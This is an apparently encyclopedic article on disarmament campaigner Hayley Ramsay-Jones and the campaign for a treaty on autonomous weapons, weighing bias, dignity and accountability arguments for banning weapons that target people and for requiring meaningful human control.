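# Hayley Ramsay-Jones and the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons

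## Who Ramsay-Jones is and what is on the record

Hayley Ramsay-Jones is a disarmament campaigner who has represented Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a Buddhist organisation, at the United Nations in Geneva. Ramsay-Jones also helped found a working group on intersectionality inside Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Intersectionality is the study of how forms of oppression such as racism, sexism and ableism combine to affect the same people. Ramsay-Jones's work within the campaign has mostly been about this subject, specifically whom these weapons would harm most and who gets a say in the rules for them.

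The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapon systems that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulate all others so that they operate only with such control. Meaningful human control requires people to understand a weapon, limit where, when and against what it acts, and answer for its use. Diplomats call this treaty design a two-tier approach, and Human Rights Watch (2025) attributes the position to the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society groups and many governments.

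An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets based on sensor data, without a person choosing each target. Whoever launches it decides roughly where and for how long it will operate, but what it hits and when depends on whether its sensors detect something that matches the target description in its software. With a remotely piloted drone, an operator watches the video feed and picks the target, though the same aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon system if software takes over that choice. An anti-personnel autonomous weapon is one whose target description fits people, as opposed to missiles or vehicles. Campaigners also call autonomous weapons "killer robots" and, in older texts, "fully autonomous weapons".

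### The UN bodies, and how NGOs speak in them

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The member states agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the talks since 2017, and since 2024 its chair has been revising the rolling text, a draft of possible elements for an instrument. The GGE adopts decisions only when no state objects.

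The other body is the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which meets in New York each autumn to discuss disarmament and international security. Every UN member state sits on it, and it can adopt resolutions by vote. Those resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, but they can start talks.

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have no vote in either place. In the GGE they speak in the same debates as governments, and their statements can be quite technical. On 4 March 2026, Lauren Barnard, speaking for the coalition, asked delegates to delete a phrase from one section of the rolling text because the coalition wants states to negotiate that text into a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *Box IV*, 2026). In a speech to the GGE on 1 September 2026, Bonnie Docherty welcomed the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional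 Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026).

The First Committee agreed in advance to give NGOs at least an hour and a half during its 2023 general debate. On 11 October, the chair asked each NGO speaker to stop within five minutes, then suspended the meeting so that they could speak in an informal setting. The United Nations' *First Committee 9th meeting* (2023), the official verbatim record, therefore breaks off at 4.55 p.m. and resumes at 6.05. Anyone who wants to know what an NGO told the committee has to find the NGO's own copy of its statement.

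NGOs also pool their speaking time. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows these meetings, lists sixteen civil society speakers in the 2019 general debate (*Statements from First Committee 2019*, 2019). Several read joint statements, and Marta Kosmyna spoke for the whole killer robots campaign. A campaigner can easily shape a speech that somebody else reads out, and Ramsay-Jones did so in 2021.

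### SGI, the coalition and Ramsay-Jones's roles

Soka Gakkai is a community-based Buddhist organisation with more than 12 million members. Its international body, Soka Gakkai International (SGI), has had consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council since 1983 and has an Office for UN Affairs that works from New York and Geneva. Most of SGI's disarmament work concerns nuclear weapons. Its *Report on Disarmament Education Activities* (2024), which covers June 2022 to May 2024, has one section on autonomous weapons and many on nuclear abolition, youth meetings and the testimony of atomic bomb survivors.

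Soka Gakkai International (SGI) has been a member of Stop Killer Robots since 2018. It supported "Automated by Design", an exhibition on automated harm that opened near UN headquarters in October 2023, and helped organise a Caribbean conference on autonomous weapons that year (SGI, *SGI Follows Discussions on Nuclear Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2024).

The coalition, formerly called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has grown. SGI put it at more than 180 NGOs and academic partners in 2022. In an October 2025 speech, Yanitra Kumaraguru told the First Committee that it had over 270 member organisations in more than 70 countries (Stop Killer Robots, *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee*, 2025).

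Soka Gakkai International's (SGI) May 2022 press release, *SGI Buddhist Network supports launch of 'Immoral Code' film*, lists Ramsay-Jones as director of the Geneva liaison office. It is unclear whether Ramsay-Jones still holds that post. SGI's report on an August 2024 event lists Ramsay-Jones as part of its Office for UN Affairs but doesn't give a title.

In 2020 the coalition's steering committee set up a Working Group on Intersectionality and invited three people to found it because of their earlier work on the subject. They were Ramsay-Jones, Thompson Chengeta of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and Wanda Muñoz of SEHLAC, a human security network in Latin America and the Caribbean. The group first met officially that August. Its main job was to send the steering committee recommendations for making the campaign itself more diverse and inclusive and helping it take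 an intersectional approach. The remit, as described in Soka Gakkai International's *Taking an Intersectional Approach to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), did not put the group in charge of the coalition's treaty proposals.

### What Ramsay-Jones wrote, said and contributed to

Ramsay-Jones's part in the published material varies from sole author to one of several contributors.

| Date | Item | Ramsay-Jones's part |
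|---|---|---|
| Undated | Chapter "Intersectionality and Racism" in the coalition's campaigner's kit | Author |
| 15 September 2020 | Live interview on the coalition's Instagram channel | Interviewee |
| 8 October 2021 | Joint civil society statement to the First Committee | Input to a colleague's draft |
| Undated, after 2020 | "Real Stories" interview on the coalition's website | Interviewee |
| May 2022 | Comment on the film *Immoral Code* | Speaker of the comment; adviser to the filmmakers |
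| 7 December 2022 | Launch of six videos on digital dehumanisation | Host |
| 27 August 2024 | Interfaith event held alongside a GGE session | Panellist for SGI |

In *Intersectionality and Racism*, Soka Gakkai International (SGI) credits only one piece of writing to Ramsay-Jones, the kit chapter. The coalition made the kit to introduce new and existing campaigners to the issues and the steps towards a prohibition, so Ramsay-Jones was writing for activists rather than diplomats.

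There is a recording of the 2020 interview, and a summary written by Soka Gakkai International (SGI) in its own words. According to the summary, Ramsay-Jones tied armed violence to social, political and economic discrimination, and argued that weapons have been used throughout history to keep power unequal. Ramsay-Jones also asked campaigners to look for discrimination in themselves and in their own organisations, which was close to the new working group's purpose.

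Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories* carries a longer first-person account from Ramsay-Jones. In it, Ramsay-Jones complains that people can seldom find out that an algorithm has discriminated against them and have virtually no recourse if they do, while the technology repeats the discrimination quickly and on a large scale. Ramsay-Jones also argues that machines that decide who lives and who dies "haven't been normalised yet", so people alive now can still refuse them, but they must do so soon because development is under way.

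Ramsay-Jones advised on representation, race and gender for *Immoral Code*, a 23-minute documentary that the coalition produced about how far people should let machines make life-and-death decisions. "AI is not neutral", Ramsay-Jones said in SGI's press release of May 2022, adding that racism enters at every level of design, production and implementation and has led to high rates of misidentification, particularly of Black women. Viewers of the film could sign the coalition's petition for new international law, but Ramsay-Jones's comment is only about bias.

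Later that year Ramsay-Jones hosted all six videos in the coalition's campaign on digital dehumanisation, its term for reducing people to data and using that data to make decisions that affect their lives. Soka Gakkai International's *Digital Dehumanisation Campaign Videos* credits Ramsay-Jones as host and the coalition with the campaign, so quoting the definition as Ramsay-Jones's would be a mistake.

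There appears to be no published text of a speech by Ramsay-Jones to the GGE or the First Committee. Ramsay-Jones is not among the civil society speakers named for the First Committee in 2019, nor among those in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2018* (2018). Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) has entries for Chengeta's and Muñoz's organisations but none for SGI. Its *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) also has no entry for SGI in the September and December sessions, although another religious body, the World Council of Churches, spoke in December. This is weak evidence that Ramsay-Jones did not speak, because the GGE lists identify speakers only by organisation, and a member of SGI could have spoken under the coalition's name.

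The nearest thing to a GGE speech came on 27 August 2024, at a 90-minute interfaith dialogue held in the same week and on the same UN premises as a GGE session, but outside its proceedings. The World Council of Churches hosted the dialogue with the coalition's support, and about 40 people attended. Speaking for SGI as "we", Ramsay-Jones said that these weapons would choose and kill people by feeding data into algorithms written in advance, and that SGI was therefore "extremely concerned" about bias in the algorithms and the discrimination it would cause. Ramsay-Jones added that the weapons would worsen existing inequalities, with lethal consequences for marginalised groups, and that SGI felt "compelled to take a strong stand" against them. The World Council of Churches' *Faith communities take a stand against lethal autonomous weapons* reports these remarks.

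Soka Gakkai International's *Faith communities reject autonomous weapons systems* adds a religious reason for Ramsay-Jones's opposition. She cited the Buddhist idea that all life is interconnected, and drew from it that "you cannot build true happiness on someone else's suffering". In both accounts, it was another panellist, Raza Shah Khan of the Sustainable Peace and Development Organization in Pakistan, who called for a legally binding instrument. In her quoted remarks, Ramsay-Jones opposes the weapons and explains why, but does not say what a treaty should contain.

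### The joint statement of 8 October 2021

Ramsay-Jones contributed to one text that reached the First Committee, Stop Killer Robots' *Civil Society Statement on Race and Intersectionality in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), which Farah Bogani of the coalition drafted and delivered. The acknowledgment at the end lists three of Bogani's colleagues (Isabelle Jones, Clare Conboy and Ousman Noor) and "Hayley Ramsey-Jones" of SGI for their input. Because of the misspelling, a search for the correct name can miss the document. There is no indication of which sentences came from whom, so attributing any of them to Ramsay-Jones would be a guess.

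The published list shows 84 supporters at the time of delivery, including SGI. Nearly all are organisations; one exception is a member of the Scottish Parliament. UNA-UK, a British charity that signed, gave the figure as 86. Later additions brought the list to 99 by 21 October.

The statement covers disarmament as a whole. Its signatories describe weapons as tools of colonial and imperial power. Their examples include nuclear tests that drove Indigenous and Pacific Islander communities from their land, racial and gender bias in drone strikes, and the arms trade's role in gender-based violence. In the only sentence on autonomous weapons, they warn that algorithmic bias in these weapons could entrench historical oppression, deepen inequality and sustain unequal power structures.

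The signatories asked the committee to put an anti-racist, intersectional approach at the centre of disarmament, and to consider who leads the talks and who is missing from them. They did not ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons, or propose a ban or a rule on human control. The 2021 statement is therefore good evidence that 84 supporters accepted the bias argument in outline and that Ramsay-Jones helped to put it before the committee, but it does not show what Ramsay-Jones thinks a treaty should contain.

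### Where SGI itself asks for the treaty

The full demand appears only in texts that SGI issued or endorsed as an organisation. In February 2021, on the first International Day of Human Fraternity, SGI, the World Council of Churches and Pax Christi Northern California published "A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity". Soka Gakkai International (2021) quotes its call for an "urgent and firm rejection" of the development of fully autonomous weapons. The three organisations were concerned about policing as well as war, and Ekklesia (2021) reported that they were worried about weapons that lack meaningful human control.

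The second interfaith text is much closer to a treaty proposal. In the World Council of Churches' *Statement of the Inter-Faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2023), fifteen organisations, including SGI, called for a global ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that cannot be used with meaningful human control. For weapons with limited autonomy, they asked for regulation to protect that control. They also complained that ten years of work at the CCW had brought little practical progress. According to Soka Gakkai International's *Stopping Killer Robots*, this statement did go to the GGE, in May 2023. SGI credits both interfaith texts there to the groups behind them and to no individual.

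SGI has since made the demand under its own name. At a conference in Vienna on 30 April 2024, programme coordinator Hayato Yamashita delivered SGI's call for a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomy in weapons (Soka Gakkai International, *SGI at 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2024). A more detailed statement from July 2026, Soka Gakkai International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls for an international regulatory framework and, "above all", a comprehensive prohibition on systems designed to select and attack human beings.

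## The case for banning weapons that target people

Ramsay-Jones supplied one of the main arguments in the campaigner's kit for banning autonomous weapons that target people. Ramsay-Jones's chapter, which Stop Killer Robots published in the kit, is mostly about courts, police forces and search engines. It also discusses weapons because Ramsay-Jones expects them to inherit the same faults, with deadlier results.

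### From biased software to biased killing

The argument starts from the same claim as Ramsay-Jones's comment on *Immoral Code*, that racism enters AI systems at every stage. Some of it comes from the data. When police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, they make more arrests there. Those arrests go into the crime statistics, and software that relies on the statistics sends police back to the same neighbourhood. Racism also comes from the people who build the systems, who in the West are mostly white men. Ramsay-Jones argues that the products work best on people like them.

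A weapon that recognised people by similar means would make similar mistakes, so that "some groups of people will be vastly more vulnerable than others". Automation also multiplies these mistakes, because a prejudiced police officer can stop only so many people in a day, while biased software repeats the same error wherever it runs. Soldiers' errors vary from one soldier to another, but a thousand weapons running the same program would all tend to fail on the same kind of person.

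Victims would also struggle to get redress. Developers often cannot trace how a complex system reached its result, which makes discrimination hard to prove. Ramsay-Jones adds that in many countries it is already very difficult to hold police and soldiers to account for unlawfully killing people of colour. After a killing by an autonomous weapon, the family would not know whether to blame the programmer, the manufacturer, the commanding officer or the machine.

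In the chapter, as in the 2020 interview, Ramsay-Jones asks campaigners to examine their own organisations but does not go on to propose a treaty. The argument that bias justifies a ban therefore has to come from other sources.

### What the chapter's figures measured

Ramsay-Jones supports the argument with studies of civilian software, and in three cases the chapter's wording differs from what the researchers found.

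Ramsay-Jones cites a 2016 study of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. She wrote that the program gave African Americans a 45% higher risk score than comparable white offenders. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses the 45% for the likelihood of getting a higher score, not the size of the score. Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score instead of a low one, after the reporters adjusted for prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending.

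In the same study, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. Yet a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants who received one reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants. Both results are possible because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants. A weapons developer could therefore report that its system is right equally often whichever group it fires on, even though harmless members of one group are nearly twice as likely to be fired on.

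Ramsay-Jones gives a 34.4% error rate for facial recognition of dark-skinned women. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, instead tested whether three commercial programs could tell if a face was male or female, using photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. The error rate for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% for Microsoft's program to 34.7% for IBM's. The 34.4% figure is the widest gap in error rates between a program's best and worst groups. The chapter's figure of "over 19%" for darker-skinned people in general also seems to be a gap, since their error rates ranged from 12.9% to 22.4%.

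The mix-up matters because a program can be good at matching a face to a list of wanted people but bad at sorting strangers into categories, or the reverse. A weapon that targeted a named commander would match faces, while one that fired on any man of military age would sort strangers, which is closer to what Buolamwini and Gebru measured.

The third figure is the least accurate. Ramsay-Jones wrote that the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system misidentified more than 98% of the people at a London carnival of Caribbean culture. In Big Brother Watch's *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018), 98% is the share of the system's matches that were wrong (102 wrong and two correct). The journalist Jon Sharman reported the same total of 104 alerts in *Metropolitan Police's facial recognition technology 98% inaccurate, figures show* (2018). Hardly anyone in a carnival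 crowd is on a watchlist, so even a system that seldom errs will produce mostly false alerts. The figure also cannot show racial bias, because officers told Big Brother Watch that they would not record the ethnicity of the people the system flagged.

### Newer evidence

The corrected COMPAS and *Gender Shades* figures still show unequal errors, but they describe software from about a decade ago. In October 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on two newer programs. It tested both by comparing the same photographs of 401 volunteers with about 180,000 police custody images.

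British police were using the older program, made by Cognitec, to search their national database. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, gives the program's false match rate at one setting as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. An intersectional approach is meant to find differences like this, which a comparison by race alone would have hidden. A stricter setting removed the false matches for everyone, but the program then missed about 8% of the true ones.

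The replacement, made by Idemia, did far better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that it made no errors for any group across a range of settings. This is strong evidence that bias in facial recognition need not be permanent. However, the test used good photographs, and the photographers retook most blurred shots. Facial recognition is much harder when a drone is filming someone through smoke as they run away.

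People also choose the settings. Police forces got a less biased setting of the older program reversed after complaining that it produced fewer suspects, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. A commander who wanted more targets might make the same choice. When the police use the technology, trained staff check every match before anyone acts on it, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), but an autonomous weapon would act without that check.

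The evidence from live facial recognition cameras in the street is mixed. London's police reported false alerts for 0.0003% of more than three million faces, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Eight out of ten of those alerts involved Black people, but the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

A March 2026 Cambridge University study found that the police system in Essex was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than people from other ethnic groups, Computer Weekly reported. Essex Police (2026) was reassured by the lack of evidence of disproportionate false identifications. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the study, pointed out that the system is more likely to spot a Black offender who walks past the cameras than a white one. In a weapon, the same disparity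 would lead to unequal killing even if no one were misidentified.

There is much less evidence about military systems. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, held an event on the subject during a GGE session in March 2025, with speakers from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Pakistan, Panama and the United Kingdom. They warned that neglected bias, including bias about gender, ability and culture, could make autonomous weapons more likely to misidentify targets. Their worry is informed, but nobody seems to have published a weapon test comparable to the police tests.

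### Would an unbiased weapon be acceptable?

If a developer built an anti-personnel autonomous weapon that was equally accurate for every group, the simplest version of the bias argument would give no reason to ban it. That version supports a demanding test, and perhaps a moratorium until weapons pass it, which is less than the coalition and SGI want.

Other parts of Ramsay-Jones's argument would still hold if the technology became more accurate, and the strongest of these concerns the list of targets. Ramsay-Jones describes the London police's "Gangs Matrix", in which 78% of the people listed were Black, although the police's own figures put the Black share of those responsible for violent offences at 27%. A Californian gang database had entries for 42 infants under a year old, 28 of whom had supposedly admitted to being gang members, presumably because of careless data entry. A weapon that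 matched faces perfectly against such a list would still kill the wrong people. Soka Gakkai International similarly warns in its July 2026 statement that weapons could attack people because of a profile that treats their group as criminal.

Ramsay-Jones also argues that communities of colour tend to suffer the harms of new technology without getting the benefits, citing a 19th-century American doctor who experimented on enslaved Black women. Greater accuracy wouldn't fix this either. But the same objection applies to any weapon that powerful states use on weaker populations, including aircraft with pilots, so it's a poor reason to single out autonomous weapons.

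The accountability argument still partly holds if autonomous weapons become more accurate. There would be fewer wrongful deaths, but each would be just as hard to attribute to anyone. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a commander who launched a well-tested weapon that then failed unpredictably had no such intent. Alexander Blanchard notes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, but that principle doesn't establish whom a bereaved family could take to court. The same problem arises when a weapon designed to target vehicles mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Accountability is therefore a good reason to require human control over all autonomous weapons, but a weaker reason to ban only those that target people.

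### The dignity argument

The argument from dignity applies even when a weapon makes no errors. Salena Barry presented the coalition's version to a UN General Assembly meeting on 12 May 2025, in Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Barry said that "autonomous weapons do not 'see' you as a human being" but sense a collection of data points, and that no machine can recognise someone as a bearer of rights or grasp what it means to end a life. Barry applied the concern about digital dehumanisation to military victims as well as civilians, which implies that even a flawless attack on an enemy soldier would wrong the soldier.

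Soka Gakkai International argues that weapons which reduce people to "data" make killing seem trivial, and connects this with the Buddhist principle of the dignity of life. Its late president, Daisaku Ikeda, wrote in 2019 that autonomous weapons also create an "ethical disconnect" between whoever starts an attack and the fighting. Unlike software, a soldier may see that the enemy is also frightened and hold fire, or may feel remorse afterwards and want peace.

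A sceptic can point out that an artillery shell doesn't recognise anybody either, and that gunners who fire at map coordinates may never see the people they kill. If dignity required the killer to recognise the victim as a person, much ordinary warfare would already violate it. A defender of the ban can answer that the gunners at least decided to fire at that place and moment, whereas nobody decides to attack the particular person an autonomous weapon selects. The difference is real but smaller than talk of machines deciding who dies implies. Whether it justifies a ban is a moral judgement that test data can't settle.

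### The case against a ban

Governments that oppose new rules mainly argue that existing law is enough. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. A weapon that cannot meet these requirements is already unlawful. Russia told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that it saw "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions, and Israel called the existing law a sufficient framework.

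One argument for a ban is that existing law leaves each state to judge its own weapons. Another is that the rule on excessive harm weighs the number of expected civilian casualties, regardless of whether they all come from one ethnic group, so a biased weapon could comply with it. Norway argued in the same consultation that a prohibition has to be binding to have any effect.

Some scholars think that machines could behave better than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots feel neither fear nor anger and can hold their fire longer, because they don't have to protect themselves. Soka Gakkai International responds to the claim about precision by asking whether states would still accept these weapons if others used them against their own people. This is a weak reply, because if the weapons did spare civilians, the people under attack would have more reason than anyone to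 prefer them.

To identify lawful targets, the machine has to judge what people are doing and why. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding animals, and a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. Blanchard thinks the technology in itself is unlikely to be able to tell civilians from soldiers on a modern battlefield. That may be true today, but facial recognition improved from the *Gender Shades* era to the Idemia results in under a decade, and a permanent ban shouldn't depend on a prediction that software will never be able to make these distinctions.

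Opponents can also say that combatants are lawful targets. Soldiers may shoot an enemy who is asleep, and no rule requires them to consider that person's humanity first. But the law does restrict how soldiers may harm even lawful targets. A CCW protocol of 1995 bans laser weapons designed to blind, even against soldiers who may lawfully be killed. States can therefore ban a weapon for what it does to combatants. Supporters of a ban would still have to persuade them that letting software select people as targets is a comparable wrong.

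### A sentry gun and an anti-tank munition

A sentry gun on a border tower could use a thermal camera to monitor a strip of ground and software to fire at any warm, upright, human-sized shape that enters. The ban would cover this gun because it is an anti-personnel autonomous weapon.

Suppose a weapon fires on human shapes and detects them perfectly. It will fire on an enemy scout, but also on a shepherd looking for a lost goat and a soldier walking over to surrender. It may ignore someone who is crawling or using a wheelchair. Better detection wouldn't help, because a person's shape doesn't show whether they are a threat. An army could fence off the area and put up signs, which would protect most shepherds but not the soldier who wants to surrender.

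The ban would not cover a munition that circles over a battlefield and dives at anything whose heat and radar signature matches a tank's. Whoever launches it knows that it will probably kill the three or four soldiers inside, but it counts as a weapon that targets objects because its sensors are set to detect tanks. The rules on human control would apply to it instead.

The objection that these weapons reduce people to data seems to apply to the tank's crew as much as to the scout, since nobody chose the crew members individually. Supporters of the ban still have good practical reasons to distinguish between targeting people and targeting tanks. Civilians rarely drive tanks, so a tank's outline is much better evidence of a military target than a person's. The crew can also get away from what the weapon is looking for by climbing out of the tank, which isn't possible when the weapon is looking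 for a human body. These reasons have more to do with sparing civilians and soldiers who surrender than with dignity.

Other targets are harder to classify. A munition that searches for motorcycles formally targets objects, but it will hit the riders. A weapon's software might lock on to a rifle or a phone signal and kill whoever is carrying it. A commander might also send an anti-vehicle munition after a car because of who is inside. Soka Gakkai International's proposed ban covers weapons designed to target people, so it would not cover this last munition. A ban that also covered weapons "used" to target people would, but the weapon's legality would then depend on the commander's intention, which inspectors cannot see. Inspectors would also have trouble with software updates, since a manufacturer could add a human target description to a munition it had sold for attacking tanks.

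The negotiators of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines had a similar problem. They covered mines designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, and left out mines designed for vehicles. Arguments followed about vehicle mines so sensitive that a person can set them off, but the treaty still had value despite this unclear boundary. Anyone who drafts a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons will still have to choose whether to define them by the target description in the software, the purpose of the design or the way armed forces use them.

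### Who backs the ban, and what the draft contains

The ICRC is probably the ban's most influential supporter. According to Soka Gakkai International (SGI), the ICRC proposed a provision against anti-personnel autonomous weapons at the GGE's March 2026 meeting and called it essential for compliance with international humanitarian law. The coalition backed the proposal, and SGI aligned itself with both in July. Blanchard quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed".

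Support among governments is harder to measure. SGI says 70 states have backed a joint statement saying they are ready to negotiate a legally binding instrument, up from 42 in September 2025, but some of those states may not support this particular ban.

The GGE has treated bias mainly as something to reduce. In May 2023 the Philippines asked it to spell out the risks of racial and gender bias, and Mexico wanted measures to prevent bias rather than mitigate it. The group's final report that year encouraged states to "reduce unintended bias" and did not mention race.

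In January 2026, the rolling text did not ban weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch called for a ban that month, citing algorithmic bias and human dignity, and complained that the draft's first five paragraphs on prohibitions and duties largely repeated existing law. The ICRC tried to address the missing ban with a proposal in March, and in July SGI was still urging states to make the ban "a key pillar" of the new rules. The January draft did already contain two paragraphs of obligations on human control.

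## What meaningful human control would require

A ban on targeting people would leave most autonomous weapons legal, because their target descriptions match missiles, vehicles or radars. The requirement of meaningful human control is meant to govern these remaining weapons.

Few delegations calling for meaningful human control ask for a person to steer the weapon by hand. In September 2026 the ICRC told the GGE that international humanitarian law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the particular attack, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript with only approximate wording. A commander can therefore exercise much of the control before launch.

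### What a commander must know, limit and be able to do

A commander has to know which sensor readings the software treats as a target, and what else produces them. Lauren Barnard of Stop Killer Robots told the GGE in March 2026 that control depends on understanding a weapon's effects in the place where it will operate. The coalition argued that this in turn requires the weapon to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), Jennifer Menninger asked for "functional understanding", which doesn't require commanders to read the code. It is roughly the understanding of a driver who knows that brakes work badly on ice but doesn't know the chemistry of the pads.

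Barnard also warned that realistic simulations can show only how simpler, "deterministic" weapons will behave. The coalition presumably uses "deterministic" to mean software whose rules an engineer could write down. A trained neural network can also be deterministic, in that it gives the same output for the same input every time, and still surprise its makers.

The coalition also wants limits on the area a weapon searches, how long it operates and how many attacks it makes, because a commander's knowledge goes out of date. The commander judges the scene at launch, and the longer and further the weapon searches, the less the scene matches that judgement. Limits on area and duration reduce this mismatch. A limit on the number of attacks stops the weapon from repeating a mistake, and Norway described it as a practical way to make users reauthorise the weapon before it continues.

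The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A tank's status doesn't change with its use, whereas a civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to its normal route.

People must also be able to intervene after launch. They need a way to switch the weapon off, and the weapon must not change its own mission. Belgium wanted only the system's operators to be able to approve a change of mission, because otherwise an employee of the manufacturer could do it. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. The condition can sensibly require that people be able to call off a search, but not that they be able to stop every strike.

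Finally, someone has to answer for the result. Menninger argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. If a commander met the other conditions by knowing how a weapon tended to fail and choosing its limits, a court can ask whether those limits were reasonable.

### Why the coalition would ban what nobody can control

In 2018, Human Rights Watch told the CCW on the campaign's behalf that requiring meaningful human control was the same thing as banning these weapons, "if the human control is truly meaningful". The two-tier approach allows autonomous weapons that people can control through limits, so it needs a separate ban on those they can't control.

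Barnard said the coalition believes that many of the more complex systems could not be subject to meaningful human control. Whatever the limits on area or time, a commander would not know what such a weapon was going to attack inside the area. A ban would also prohibit the weapon before anyone bought it, whereas a rule about its use would leave an officer under fire to decide whether it could be used.

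Under the coalition's approach, an army might have to give up a more accurate weapon because it is harder to understand. For example, a complex image classifier might mistake fewer tractors for tanks than a simple heat sensor does, even if nobody can explain how it tells them apart. The coalition could reply that the accuracy was measured in tests, and that an enemy can choose to make the battlefield different from those tests. This is a good reply if the weapon is used in a town full of smoke and decoys, but it is weaker if the weapon is used on open sea.

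### Where Ramsay-Jones's remarks fit

In the kit chapter, Ramsay-Jones criticizes untraceable software and unaccountable killing, and these criticisms support the conditions on knowledge and responsibility. In the "Real Stories" interview, Ramsay-Jones also objects to machines deciding who lives and dies.

The detailed rule comes from the coalition. Ramsay-Jones's published remarks do not propose limits on target types, area, duration or the number of attacks, a duty to keep a means of intervention, or a ban on weapons that nobody can control. The rule also only partly meets the objection to machines deciding who dies, because software under meaningful human control could still choose which tank crew to kill. Taken literally, the objection would require a much wider ban.

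### A ship at sea and a munition over a town

Suppose a warship has an automatic defence against missiles that fly just above the sea, and an army has a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. All the limits in the table are invented.

| Condition | Ship's missile defence | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Target description | Anything below 100 metres, faster than 200 metres per second and heading for the ship | Lorries of a model that both the enemy army and local builders drive |
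| Known way to fail | A friendly jet flying low towards the ship | Any civilian lorry of that model |
| Area | Within 6 km of the ship, on open sea | 16 square km of streets |
| Duration | 10 minutes | 6 hours |
| Number of attacks | 8, then an officer must authorise more | 1, which destroys the munition |
| Intervention | An officer can switch it off | Jamming cuts the radio link after an hour |
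| Responsibility | The officer who switched it on | The commander who launched it |

The ship's defence meets the conditions, although no officer approves each shot. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second crosses the last 6 km in 20 seconds, too little time for a considered decision. The officer exercises control earlier, by checking that no friendly aircraft are nearby and by switching the system on only when an attack seems likely. Very little else at sea flies that low and fast, so the system is unlikely to encounter anything unexpected in ten minutes of operation.

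The munition does not meet most of the requirements. Its commander knows that it confuses army lorries with builders' lorries but can't know how many of each will be in the streets at noon. A lorry that carried ammunition at dawn may be delivering bricks outside a school by then. Nobody can recall the munition after the first hour.

The munition does pass the test on the number of attacks, but only because it can explode just once, and a commander who launched thirty would have thirty attacks under way. The munition also seems to pass the test on responsibility, since everyone knows who launched it. Under existing law, it would be hard to prove that this person was at fault for hitting the bricks. A binding control rule would make that easier, because the commander would have broken the rule by launching the munition on those terms.

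The same munition could probably meet the conditions if it searched for tanks for fifteen minutes over an empty stretch of road, with a working radio link. Meaningful human control depends mostly on how people use a weapon, and the coalition's extra ban makes sense only for weapons that no commander could use within such limits.

### What the 2026 drafts contained

The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), the version that delegates debated in March 2026, covers most of these conditions under the name "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. They should also either be able to deactivate the weapon in time or fit it with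 a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism. The draft also includes testing and training, so that operators understand what the weapon can and can't do.

The list's weak point is the verb "should", which makes it advice. The draft does firmly prohibit using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. This is close to the coalition's proposed ban on uncontrollable weapons, but it only requires compliance with existing law.

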